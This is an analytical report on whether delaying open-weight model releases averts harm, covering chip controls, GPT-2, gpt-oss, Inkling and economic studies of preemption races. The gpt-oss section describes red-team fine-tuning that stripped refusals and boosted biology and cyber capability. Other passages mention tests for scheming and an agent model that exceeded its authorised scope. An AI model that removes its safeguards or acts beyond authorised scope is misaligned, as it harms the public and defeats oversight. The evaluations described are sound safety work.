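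Distillation may also spread dangerous capabilities more slowly than harmless ones. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly on exploits. A hosted model that refuses to write exploits gives a copier few examples to learn from, even if it answers other programming questions freely. This would be consistent with Epoch's finding of a six- to seven-month lag in cyber capabilities and a four-month lag in general capabilities, although Epoch measured the two on different tests and in different periods.

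### What would chip controls and limits on open release do?

Commey points out that American chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. Renting advanced American chips in foreign data centres is one way around the controls, but under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, companies need a licence to provide Chinese developers with large amounts of such computing power. *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026), a Russian summary of Reuters' reporting, puts the threshold at roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips and reports that data centres already providing these services have 90 days to obtain a licence.

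Moonshot rents most of its computing power abroad. If it loses this access entirely, it expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to one of The Business Times' sources. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could then slip to mid-2027. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the new rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

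The rule will probably slow some developers more than others. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.4 in November and claims it performs as well as models three or four times its size. If that is true, better design can make up for some of the missing chips.

Suppose two open developers can each match a closed model at a rate of 2 a year. Their combined rate is 4, and withholding the closed model's weights averts 8 percent of the harm. If the controls halve one developer's rate, the share rises to 10 percent. If they halve both, it rises to 15 percent. Controls that slow every developer therefore raise the value of waiting much more than a delay at a single company does.

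A Chinese limit on open release would have a wider effect, because Chinese companies developed every leading model in the table of open leaders. Up to July 2026, however, Beijing's policy favored open release. Commey describes a 2025 government plan that calls for cross-border open-source communities, and says that Chinese rules mainly regulate public services inside the country. The American government wasn't restricting open models much either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that a new voluntary White House framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones.

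A policy change in Beijing would slow many open developers at once. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance of a limit that cuts the combined rate from 2 releases a year to 0.5, leaving mainly developers in other countries. The expected avertable share then rises from 15 to 20 percent.

Companies can also stop publishing for commercial reasons. Alibaba had the best open model for much of 2025, but in the spring of 2026 it offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through hosted access.

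## What did past delays of weight releases gain?

Developers that delayed publishing weights learned a good deal about their models, but in the best-documented cases (GPT-2 in 2019, gpt-oss in 2025 and several models in 2026) nothing they learned stopped the release. Rivals published similar models in the meantime, which changed how the developers judged the risk more than it changed their release dates.

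### GPT-2: nine months in four stages

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to generate fake news, impersonate others in emails or fill social media with abusive posts. The model came in four versions, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). OpenAI published the smallest immediately and the others one at a time. By Commey's count, the largest came 264 days after the announcement.

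OpenAI wanted to study each size of GPT-2 before publishing the next, and to give the public time to get used to machine-written text, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Other groups were working on similar models throughout.

| Month in 2019 | What OpenAI published | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124-million version | |
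| May | 355-million version, and sample texts from all four | The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented GROVER but held back its large versions |
| June | | Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, decided not to publish his own 1.5-billion model |
| August | 774-million version | A group at Brown University published a 1.5-billion copy |
| September | | Salesforce published CTRL, with 1.63 billion parameters |
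| November | 1.5-billion version | |

### What did OpenAI learn from the GPT-2 delay?

The finding most relevant to the last release came from a Cornell University study in which people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text. In its final release post, OpenAI reported average scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI said it was more inclined to publish the largest model because it was only slightly more convincing than the 774-million version, which was already public.

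Other findings were less reassuring. In August, OpenAI reported that 72 percent of one group of readers found selected GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. In the same post, OpenAI said that such results made it more cautious about releasing models and announced the release of the 774-million-parameter version.

Detection didn't improve enough either. OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest model with about 95 percent accuracy, but OpenAI had estimated that a detector would need 99.9 to 99.99 percent in real use. If OpenAI was waiting for a reliable detector, nine months wasn't long enough.

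Solaiman and colleagues looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people discussing how to misuse the model, but no working code, and most of those people understood little about the technology. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the researchers attributed the early interest to press coverage of the announcement.

They could not watch governments or sophisticated criminal groups in the same way, although they considered these the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse the model. Their evidence was therefore weakest for the most capable attackers. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute did show that misuse was possible when they trained GPT-2 on extremist writing until it produced propaganda for four ideologies.

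Publishing in stages let OpenAI see what the public did with the smaller models, which private testing could not show. The 774-million-parameter version was almost as convincing as the largest, so its record was a reasonable guide to what would happen when the largest was released. But that record covered less than three months, and OpenAI would have learned much less from staging about a danger that appeared only in the largest model.

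### What had others published by November 2019?

Leahy's attempt shows how hard it can be to tell whether a copy is comparable. His model had as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, and he used at least as much hardware to train it. Yet in *Addendum*, a note to his announcement, Leahy reports that his model was far worse at predicting text. Its error score was 43.8 on one standard test, compared with 18.7 for GPT-2, and 109.5 on another, compared with 8.6. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2.

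Leahy still decided not to publish it. He thought its faults were easy to fix and that someone could save a lot of computing power by starting from his weights. Lawfare reports that he also wanted to help set norms for responsible release.

The Brown University group did release its copy of GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe in *OpenGPT-2* how two master's students with no experience of language modelling trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with computing power that Google provided. At cloud prices, one training run would have cost about $50,000. The copy predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most tests, so it is the best candidate for a rival release of comparable weights. It came out six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and more than two months before OpenAI published its largest version.

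The students had adapted the code of GROVER, so its developers helped a replicator while holding back their own large models.

CTRL was slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer, because users could add a code to request a particular kind of text, such as a product review. It may therefore have been more useful for writing fake reviews than the model OpenAI was still withholding.

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) at Salesforce argue in *CTRL* that voluntary moratoriums have a poor record of controlling technologies with many uses. Before publishing, they had experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, review the release, and they worked through scenarios of possible misuse. Salesforce therefore did some of the same work as OpenAI without a long public delay.

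These releases reduced what OpenAI could gain by waiting. At the discount rate of 0.35 used earlier, a delay of 264 days prevents 22 percent of a model's total harm if nobody else publishes. If comparable weights appear after six months, it prevents 16 percent, and the remaining months add nothing. That is an upper limit for GPT-2, because the calculation assumes that attackers would have started using the model on the first day.

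### Did the copies change OpenAI's plan?

In August 2019, OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although none had yet published a full-size model. The rival hazard λ therefore depends on whether replicators choose to publish, as well as on what they can build.

In its November post, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its original plan in order to give the community a test case of a full staged release. This reason has little to do with keeping GPT-2 away from attackers. Solaiman and colleagues concede that secrecy was no longer workable, because OpenAI had already described the model and a motivated group could reproduce it.

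In August, OpenAI said it intended to publish the largest model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change that plan. Neither gave it a reason to stop, so it released the model roughly as planned.

The delay also affected what rivals did. According to Lawfare, the developers of GROVER held back their large version partly because of OpenAI's argument, and AI21 Labs published only a model of a size that was already available. But Gokaslan and Cohen's group built its copy because OpenAI had not released the original. The earlier formulas treat λ as fixed, but here OpenAI's decision to withhold probably slowed the cautious laboratories and gave at least one replicator a reason to start.

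OpenAI and the groups trying to replicate GPT-2 knew little about each other's work. Before announcing the model, OpenAI was unsure whether other laboratories would publish something similar, or how soon. Solaiman and colleagues write that they were later largely unable to find out how far the replication attempts had got. OpenAI therefore had to choose the length of its delay with only a rough idea of when others might release a similar model. Gokaslan and colleagues tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers about technical details, without success.

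The delay may also have slowed defensive work. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI's results give this some support, because detectors trained on text from the smaller models did worse on text from the larger ones.

However, OpenAI had published sample texts from all four versions in May, so outside researchers could train a detector on the largest model's writing without having its weights. They still couldn't retrain that model and check whether their detectors worked on the new output. This gap mattered because the Middlebury researchers found that retraining GPT-2 made its text much harder for GROVER to detect.

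### gpt-oss: testing for the worst case

OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 with gpt-oss, which it had postponed twice. The second postponement came in July, on the day Moonshot published Kimi K2, a rival open model, and lasted only a few weeks.

Before the release, OpenAI tried to find out what a capable attacker could do with the weights. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing but could not build a similar model from scratch. They then fine-tuned the model as such an attacker might, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

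They first removed the model's refusals using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour the trainer wants. They rewarded answers to dangerous requests, and the model almost stopped refusing unsafe requests but kept its general abilities.

They then trained it separately for biology and for cyberattacks. For biology, they gave the model a web browser and a mix of public and private questions. They also had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, plant errors in laboratory instructions for gpt-oss to find. For cyberattacks, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

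The biology training made a clear difference, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The model scored above the expert baseline on long written questions about planning a biological attack, but was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three.

The comparison with o3 matters because OpenAI had already judged that model to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

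The cyber training achieved very little. The original model had no refusals to remove on these tasks, and browsing the web rarely helped. Without hints, the model failed every exercise in a simulated network. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional-level challenges.

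This study used malicious fine-tuning to estimate directly what a well-funded attacker would do with the model, without exposing anyone to it. OpenAI lacked this kind of evidence in 2019 because it could not determine from monitoring forums what such an attacker would do with GPT-2. A developer needs enough time to gather this evidence, but waiting longer adds nothing by itself.

The results may still understate the danger. Wallace and colleagues used a fairly small training set and simple tools, and they note that better tools have helped models in other studies. Someone with more specialised data might also get more capability from the weights.

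### Did Kimi K2 make gpt-oss look safer?

OpenAI considered marginal risk more heavily for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases, because it could do little about misuse after publishing the weights. Each new rival open model could therefore make gpt-oss look less risky by comparison.

Wallace and colleagues compared it with DeepSeek-R1 (the May version), Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The last column below is inferred from which rival came closest.

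| Internal biology test | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning | Did the rivals' July releases narrow its lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | About level with Kimi K2 | Probably |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 | No, the closest rival was already out in May |
| Written questions on planning an attack | Within the margin of error of all three | Hardly, because DeepSeek-R1 was already level |
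| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Clearly better than all three | No, it kept its lead |

Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking therefore seem to have lowered the measured marginal risk on one of four tests. OpenAI and the non-profit SecureBio had completed a second set of biology tests before either model came out, so neither affected those results. In that second set, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser.

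OpenAI had finished the SecureBio tests by the day it announced the second postponement. The extra weeks gave it time to compare its model with Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which it could hardly have done on the earlier schedule.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but not the rival models they compared it with. An attacker could have fine-tuned those models too, so the study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

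Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to publish gpt-oss. They rely on both the comparison with open rivals and the model's own ability. Since gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3, and o3 was below the "High" level, OpenAI could probably have justified the release even if Kimi K2 had not existed.

### Inkling: when rivals set the standard

In July 2026, Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling and a smaller version. Neither was among the most capable models of the time, and the company says it therefore mainly asked whether the release would add material risk beyond that of open models already available.

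Before publishing Inkling, Thinking Machines tested it on dangerous subjects and on harmful requests in 17 languages, using images and sound as well as text. It also gave four outside organisations early access. Two of them were FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. Like OpenAI, Thinking Machines fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous it could become.

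In Thinking Machines' own tests, Inkling's results were in line with those of other open models. The company considered this important but not sufficient, because a model with ordinary scores can still add risk if it is easier to adapt or accepts more kinds of input. After looking at those features too, the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

This is the clearest case of rivals' releases affecting a decision. If no similar open models had existed, the same test results would have meant a larger added risk, and the company's argument for publishing would have failed. A developer that trails the best open models can therefore make its own release easier to justify by waiting for others to publish. Their releases raise the baseline against which its model's added risk is measured, but they don't make the model any safer.

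Thinking Machines instead proposes to widen access to more dangerous models in steps, for instance through monitored hosted access, then fine-tuning on its own servers, or early access for vetted defenders. At each step, it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. It says the steps have to follow one another quickly, or what defenders learn will be out of date.

GPT-2 is a precedent for staged release, but OpenAI's early stages were smaller models, which it could not take back once it had published their weights. A developer could withdraw hosted access to the full model, though offering that access would also expose the model to distillation. Inkling was not a hard test of the policy, because other open models already had similar capabilities.

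### Kimi K3 and Muse Spark: waiting for other reasons

Kimi K3's weights came out eleven days after hosted access began. RedMonk, an analyst firm, puts the usual gap for Chinese developers at 10 to 14 days in its September 2026 review, *How to Think About Open Weight Models*. RedMonk argues that safety reviews explained most of the early delays in publishing weights, but that commercial reasons are now much more likely.

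The regularity of the gap fits this explanation. If developers were waiting for test results, some models would presumably take much longer than others. Offering hosted access before releasing the weights also makes the developer the only seller of its model for a short time.

A delay made for commercial reasons can still be useful for safety if the developer monitors what happens in the meantime. In the earlier worked example without rivals, postponing the release by eleven days would lose only about 0.02 of its value of 2, so the wait would be worthwhile even if it exposed just one in 280 dangerous models. Eleven days of public use might well reveal an obvious problem, but would provide little evidence of what attackers could do after retraining the weights.

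Rivals had little time to affect Moonshot's decision, and GLM-5.3 came out only after Moonshot had published.

Meta delayed releasing Muse Spark's weights with no fixed end date. When it announced the model in the spring of 2026, it kept the weights closed and described Spark as "not suitable for open sourcing". In August it announced Muse Glimmer, a smaller open model distilled from Spark. It also promised to open Spark, but had not done so by RedMonk's review in early September.

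Meta changed its position after a summer of strong Chinese open releases, including Kimi K3. Those releases may have persuaded Meta that withholding Spark no longer achieved much, or that the company was losing users to free models. New test results could also explain the change. The sequence of events doesn't show which explanation is right.

Meta has promised to publish the weights but has not set a date. It could still decide against publishing if it found a serious danger, and it would give up less by doing so than a company that had set a date. Meta has left weights unpublished before. RedMonk gives the example of Behemoth, the largest model in the Llama 4 family.

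The length of a delay depends on the starting date. RedMonk gives 96 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, while Commey treats it as a same-day release because Meta published the weights when it announced the model. RedMonk probably counts from an earlier preview. Gpt-oss also had no delay by Commey's measure, even though it was postponed twice. RedMonk's claim that American developers often take a hundred days or more is therefore hard to compare with the Chinese figure.

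### What would have happened without the delays?

Nobody observed what would have happened if developers had published these models immediately. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse during the nine months it delayed the full release of GPT-2. The delay may have prevented misuse, but OpenAI would have found the same evidence if the model was too weak to be of much use to attackers, or if the most capable attackers used the smaller versions unnoticed.

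Comparing misuse before and after November 2019 would help to separate them. If the delay was holding back serious harm, misuse should have risen once the largest model's weights were public. Solaiman and colleagues could not make this comparison because they completed their report for the day of the final release. Even a rise would have been hard to interpret, since OpenGPT-2 and CTRL were already available.

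GPT-2, gpt-oss and Inkling were all released in the end, but that doesn't show the tests were pointless. Three cases are too few to show how often testing stops a release. In the worked example, where one model in five is dangerous, three models in a row would pass even perfect tests about half the time.

The choice of cases makes this problem worse. They are well known largely because the developers published both the weights and an account of how they decided. If a delay revealed a serious danger, the company might never release the model and say nothing about it. Outsiders could not distinguish that model from one shelved because it performed badly or because hosted access earned more. Commey likewise warns that his five release histories, which include GPT-2, gpt-oss and Kimi K3, cannot show how common each kind of delay is.

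A few cases can still disprove general claims. OpenGPT-2 shows that a small team without a frontier research programme could reproduce a withheld model within six months, at least in 2019. OpenAI's response shows that developers do not always rush to release their weights when others publish first. But OpenAI had no GPT-2 sales to protect and wanted to demonstrate a staged release, so its decision to wait is weak evidence about companies that now compete for revenue.

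Future delays would be more informative if developers said before testing which results would block publication, because outsiders could later check whether the tests could have changed anything. In 2019, OpenAI named partner findings and malicious use as possible reasons not to publish but set no threshold for either. Commey suggests recording four dates for every model: when the developer announces it, when hosted access opens, when the weights are published, and when particular groups of users can actually run it, which is the hardest date to establish.

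## Do people and firms in fact rush when they may be beaten?

People and firms act sooner when a rival may get ahead of them, but how much sooner depends on what the loser keeps. Students in an experiment became far less patient once they had competitors, and biologists finish their most contested projects faster and less carefully. Property developers and hospitals also respond to rivals, but only partly because they want to be first. Nobody seems to have run a comparable study of AI release dates, so the evidence on AI laboratories comes from individual launches.

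### A race in the laboratory

*Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010) tested the theory on 72 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Each student watched the value of an investment change on a screen. The value started at 50 and moved up or down by 3 percent five times a second, with a slight upward drift. Students could invest at any moment and earned the value at that moment minus a private cost between 50 and 80. But at each step, the opportunity had a 0.7 percent chance of vanishing in one version of the game and a 0.3 percent chance in the other.

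The students first played ten rounds alone. They then played 25 rounds in groups of three, in which only the first to invest earned anything. Nobody knew the others' costs or saw their moves until the round was over.

In theory, a lone student with a cost of 65 should wait until the value reaches about 98 in the first version and 117 in the second. In a group of three, the same student should invest at slightly under 70 in both. In a 2008 working paper, Anderson and colleagues estimate that students invested at a median value of about 80 or 87 when alone, depending on the version, and 66 or 67 in groups. The version affected when students invested if they played alone, but had no detectable effect once they had rivals.

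The groups behaved much as the theory predicts, but most of the lone students invested well before they should have. Competition therefore lowered the investment value by less than predicted, and some of the haste that people blame on rivals may be ordinary impatience.

The students became hastier with experience. In the rounds that revealed nearly everyone's choice, they first demanded a margin of 7 to 8 points over their cost, but by the last group round the fitted trend had fallen to about 4.4 points in one version and 2.7 in the other. The best fixed margin against their rivals' choices was 7.5 points. The computer drew new groups for every round, so nobody could reach an understanding with a regular opponent. AI laboratories face the same few rivals at every release, so they have more opportunity to develop mutual restraint.

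The student with the lowest cost won about 80 percent of the time, and the one with the highest cost won less than 5 percent. An AI developer's losses from publishing weights include the sales it gives up and the harm it expects to be held responsible for. In a race, the developer with the least to lose therefore tends to release first, and that may be the one that worries least about harm.

### Builders, hospitals and drive-in theatres

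Outside the laboratory, economists have to infer the effect of rivals from records of what firms did. Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2009), in *Irreversible investment, real options, and competition*, studied 1,214 condominium projects built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. They estimated how the chance that a developer would build in a given month depended on local prices, price volatility and the number of nearby sites where others might build.

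When volatility rose by one standard deviation, the rate of building fell by 13 percent, about as much as it would have if prices had dropped by 9 percent. Option theory predicts this delay, which shrank as competition grew. At a site with 50 percent more potential competitors than average, the same rise in volatility reduced the rate by only 9 percent. For the 5 percent of projects with the most competitors, volatility had almost no effect.

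The number of competitors had no measurable effect on its own, but it weakened the effect of uncertainty. Bulan and colleagues argue that this makes other explanations less likely. If attractive neighbourhoods simply drew more developers and faster building, the number of competitors should have predicted early building on its own. If developers merely disliked risk, volatility should have delayed them just as much where they had many competitors.

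Developers were also more likely to build when they could expect prices to fall quickly. This fits an earlier model by Grenadier, in which owners of competing sites rush to build before the market gets worse. AI model weights lose value as better models appear, so a laboratory may likewise hurry to publish an ageing model.

The Vancouver data include only finished projects. They leave out owners who gave up on building because of rivals, so the study can't show how often competition prevents an investment altogether.

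Firms can respond strongly to competitors without racing them. In *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, Schmidt-Dengler (2006) studied when American hospitals bought MRI scanners and separated two effects of competition. One is business stealing, in which other hospitals' scanners take patients and so change what a new scanner would earn. The other is preemption, in which a hospital changes its purchase date to get ahead of the others. Competition substantially changed adoption dates and profits, but preemption explained only a small share of the change. A laboratory that brings a release forward after a rival's launch may likewise be trying to win back users it has already lost.

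Preemption is easier to detect where it should matter most. *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* covers American drive-in theatres between 1945 and 1957. In small and large markets, owners could be fairly sure how many theatres would eventually open. Opening early could deter a rival only in mid-sized markets, where it was unclear whether there was room for another theatre. Early openings followed this pattern across many markets.

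Publishing weights early probably deters fewer rivals than opening a theatre did. A rival that has already trained its model can publish it at little extra cost, even if another open model has most of the users. An early release is more likely to deter a rival that has not yet paid for training.

### Drug developers learn from failed rivals

A competitor can also give a firm a reason to stop. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) examined drug projects in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works. He measured how firms' rate of abandoning their own projects changed after a competitor dropped one.

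| Project that the competitor dropped | Change in the rate at which firms dropped their own |
|---|---|
| Same market, same technology | More than doubled |
| Different market, same technology | Rose by 18 percent |
| Same market, different technology | No change on average |

When a competitor drops out, the remaining firms have more customers to gain, but they may also learn that the technology doesn't work. When both firms used the same technology, the bad news about it outweighed the benefit of less competition. Krieger estimates that without such learning, firms would have spent another 1,683 project-quarters on phase II trials, or 3.7 percent more.

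Drug firms got this information while racing, and some changed course when a rival failed. Krieger says that patents, long development times and expensive trials give them very little incentive to wait and see how competitors fare. In his model, an extra competitor with the same technology can even make a project more attractive, because the competitor's failure would save the firm from spending more on its own project.

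AI developers could learn from one another in the same way only if they announced when a test had led them to shelve a model. They would also need a reason to act on the news, because weights that are dangerous to outsiders can still attract users, whereas a drug that doesn't work earns nothing. Krieger found that firms in the final stage of trials reacted less to competitors' news, so a laboratory with finished weights may be harder to dissuade than one that is still training.

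### How much does a scientist lose by coming second?

Science is the closest match to publishing weights, because scientists give their results away in return for credit and anyone can use a result once it is public. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The biologists deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive with objective measures of each structure's quality.

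In Hill and Stein's model, scientists weigh the benefit of improving a result against the risk that another team will publish first. The model predicts that scientists will rush the most promising projects the most, because those projects attract the most competitors. The archive's records fit this prediction. Structures with more potential attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster and at lower quality.

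The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them less concerned with publishing first, which suggests that racing contributed to the lower quality. Promising structures might also be harder to determine, but if that were the whole explanation, these scientists' results should have suffered as much as everyone else's. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the low-quality structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the archive's founding in 1971.

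If AI developers behave in the same way, the most promising models will get the least testing relative to their importance. The consequences could also last longer than those of a poor protein structure, which another team can improve, because nobody can recall dangerous weights after their release.

The penalty for losing a scientific race is limited. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the same archive to identify teams that had raced each other and compare their outcomes. In a 2023 draft, they report that winners received more attention, but not all of it. The losing team was only 2.6 percent less likely to publish its work.

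The full loss of credit must be larger than 2.6 percent, because a team that publishes second also gets less attention. If the second team gets a fraction d less credit than the first, the first team's share of the total is 1/(2 − d). The table below applies several values of d to Qi's example of two AI firms, in which a firm with no rival would release after 2.40 years.

| Credit lost by coming second (d) | First mover's share | First release (years) |
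|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 2.40 |
| 2.6% | 50.7% | 1.79 |
| 10% | 52.6% | 1.33 |
| 20% | 55.6% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 0.47 |

For a developer that publishes weights mainly for credit, it therefore seems more plausible that releasing first earns somewhat more than half of the credit than that it earns everything, as winning did in the experiment. In Qi's example, a share of that size is enough to bring the first release forward by many months. This could explain why biologists hurry even though being beaten does them limited harm, but they may also overestimate how much they would lose.

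### Would a small prize make a developer skip a safety test?

Qi's firms rush because they lose very little by releasing slightly early. A developer can lose much more by skipping an important safety test, as long as it bears enough of the resulting harm.

The earlier example of a six-month safety test shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer whose rival publishes during the test can still publish afterwards and get 80 percent of the benefit. The table shows how much of the harm the developer has to bear before it prefers to test, both in this case and in a race where the second developer to publish gets nothing.

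| Average time until the rival publishes | Share of harm needed if second place is worth nothing | Share of harm needed if second place is worth 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 41% | 41% |
| 1 year | 74% | 48% |
| 6 months | 94% | 52% |
| 1 month | No share is enough | 58% |

If the winner takes everything, a nearby rival stops almost every developer from testing. If the second developer keeps 80 percent, the rival changes the decision only for developers that bear between about 40 and 60 percent of the harm. A developer that bears 10 percent would skip the test even without a rival, and one that bears 75 percent would run it even with a rival a month away. In the 80 percent case, making developers bear more of the harm would lead to more testing than removing their competitors would.

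The 80 percent figure is an assumption, and free weights could differ from scientific papers in either direction. A second team that finds the same protein structure provides useful confirmation of the first result, while a second model with the same abilities may add little. But the second model may be better or cheaper to run, and users can switch to it the same day.

The people in these studies also bore the consequences of many of their own mistakes. A student who invested too early earned fewer points, and a builder who misjudged the market lost money. A developer that publishes dangerous weights may bear only a small part of the harm. The studies are therefore better evidence of how developers trade quality for speed than of how they treat risks to other people.

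### What do AI launch dates show?

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. One of the companies may have moved its launch to avoid coming second. But same-day releases fit the basic two-firm preemption game less well than they fit games in which both firms hold back until one moves. The releases could therefore have ended either a race or a long wait by both companies.

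Launches by rival companies on the same day could also be a coincidence. Suppose four companies each make ten notable launches a year on random working days. Any two of them would launch on the same day about 0.4 times a year, so the six possible pairs would share two or three launch days in total. Companies that plan around the same conferences and holidays would share more.

A better test would, like the drive-in study, compare cases where the incentive to preempt a rival should be strong with cases where it should be weak. Researchers could check whether laboratories spend less time on safety tests when a rival is close to releasing a comparable model. They would need to know when each laboratory began testing and when it first planned to launch, but companies rarely publish those dates.

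Some laboratories hold back despite strong competition. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a report by *The Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI authorised. The well-documented weight releases include no such case.

OpenAI planned to offer GPT-6.1 Astra as a hosted model. It had less to lose by shelving the model than a developer with nothing else to offer, because it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and gave up only an improvement. It would also have had to answer to paying customers if the new model had exceeded its instructions while working for them. A developer that gives its weights away has no such customers, and other people run the model.

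However, OpenAI could have withdrawn a hosted model if something had gone wrong. Test results bad enough to stop a release it could reverse would have been a stronger reason not to publish the weights. The news may also have been useful to competitors. If AI laboratories respond as drug developers do, those building similar agents for similar work should be the most likely to reconsider their own releases.

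The nearest example with open weights is gpt-oss, which OpenAI postponed for the second time on the day that Moonshot published Kimi K2. Delaying instead of rushing is consistent with Qi's model, in which a firm goes back to its own best date once its only rival has released. OpenAI could no longer publish before Moonshot, though it still had other open rivals, including Alibaba.

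## What happens when every developer expects the others to release?

When developers that might publish dangerous weights say that someone else will publish anyway, each is one of the rivals the others have in mind. Each may be right that holding back alone would achieve little. But if they all act on that belief, they cause the release that each thought it could not prevent.

### Ten developers

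Suppose ten developers are building models with the same dangerous capability. Each finishes at a rate of 0.2 a year and publishes the weights at once. The first to finish expects the other nine to publish at a combined rate λ of 1.8 a year, so a rival would publish about seven months later on average. At a discount rate of 0.35 a year, the first developer's avertable share, the fraction of the harm it could prevent by withholding, is 16 percent. All ten can make this calculation correctly, even though they would avert the whole harm if they all held back.

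The table shows how much harm is averted if some developers never publish, compared with a case where the weights are public from today. A little harm is averted even if every developer publishes, because the first model takes six months on average to be released.

| Developers that hold back | Release rate of the rest, per year | Share of harm averted | Added by the last developer to hold back |
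|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 15% | |
| 1 | 1.8 | 16% | 1 point |
| 5 | 1.0 | 26% | 3 points |
| 8 | 0.4 | 47% | 10 points |
| 9 | 0.2 | 64% | 17 points |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 36 points |

The tenth developer to hold back averts about 26 times as much harm as the first. Holding back is therefore worth more to a developer that expects others to do the same, so developers can all end up holding back or all end up releasing, depending on what they expect of each other.

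Suppose everyone knows that the model is dangerous. As in the earlier worked example, publication does 40 units of harm and brings 10 of benefit, a net harm of 30. Being the one to publish is worth 6 to a developer in users and attention. If the other nine developers will publish when they can, a developer that cares about the whole net harm averts about 16 percent of it, or 4.9, by withholding. This is less than 6, so it publishes. If three of the nine will hold back, withholding averts 6.8, so it holds back too. With these numbers, everyone publishing and nobody publishing are both stable outcomes, and the developers' expectations determine which one occurs.

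A developer's expectations about its rivals matter less if it bears only a small part of the harm. If it bears less than a fifth of the harm, it would publish even if it were certain that the other nine never would. It may cite its rivals' expected releases to justify publishing, but they are not its reason. A developer can check whether this applies to it by asking whether it would still publish if nobody else were going to.

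### When is it true that someone else will publish anyway?

The argument is sound when rivals will publish regardless of what the developer does. For example, a lab with a model comparable to Kimi K3 could have relied on it in July 2026, after Moonshot opened hosted access. Chinese developers usually publish the weights within two weeks of opening hosted access, and Moonshot had no obvious reason to change its plans if another company waited.

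The argument for publishing because rivals will publish anyway is much weaker when rivals respond to each other. Suppose that two of the nine rivals will publish regardless, but the other seven would publish only because they expect everyone else to. If the first developer visibly holds back and the seven do the same, the rival release rate λ falls from 1.8 to 0.4, and withholding averts 47 percent of the harm instead of 16. A developer that assumed the higher rate would underestimate the harm it could avert by a factor of almost three, and if it published, it would confirm what the seven expected.

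Past release dates show how often rivals publish when each expects the others to. They don't show what rivals would do if a leading developer stopped, so they can't distinguish independent rivals from responsive ones. The evidence from GPT-2 is mixed, because OpenAI's delay made some laboratories more cautious but led one group to build a copy. A developer that thinks independent and responsive rivals are equally likely should expect to avert about 31 percent of the harm, the average of the shares for the two cases.

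Rivals can follow an example only if they know about it. A developer that quietly shelves a model gives them no reason to change their plans, and they may assume its model isn't ready.

### How the baseline rises

Developers can also justify a release by pointing to what others have already published. A developer that looks only at marginal risk, the risk its release adds, compares its model with the best open one. Once it publishes, its model becomes part of the baseline for the next release.

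If every developer considers a 5 percent increase in risk acceptable, and a new open model takes the lead about every eleven weeks, as has happened recently, the risk could double in three years. With 10 percent increases, it would double in about a year and a half.

This can happen even if every developer reports honestly. If safety tests can't detect a 5 percent difference, each developer will truthfully say that it found no added risk. The problem is realistic, because some of OpenAI's comparisons between gpt-oss and rival open models fell within the margin of error.

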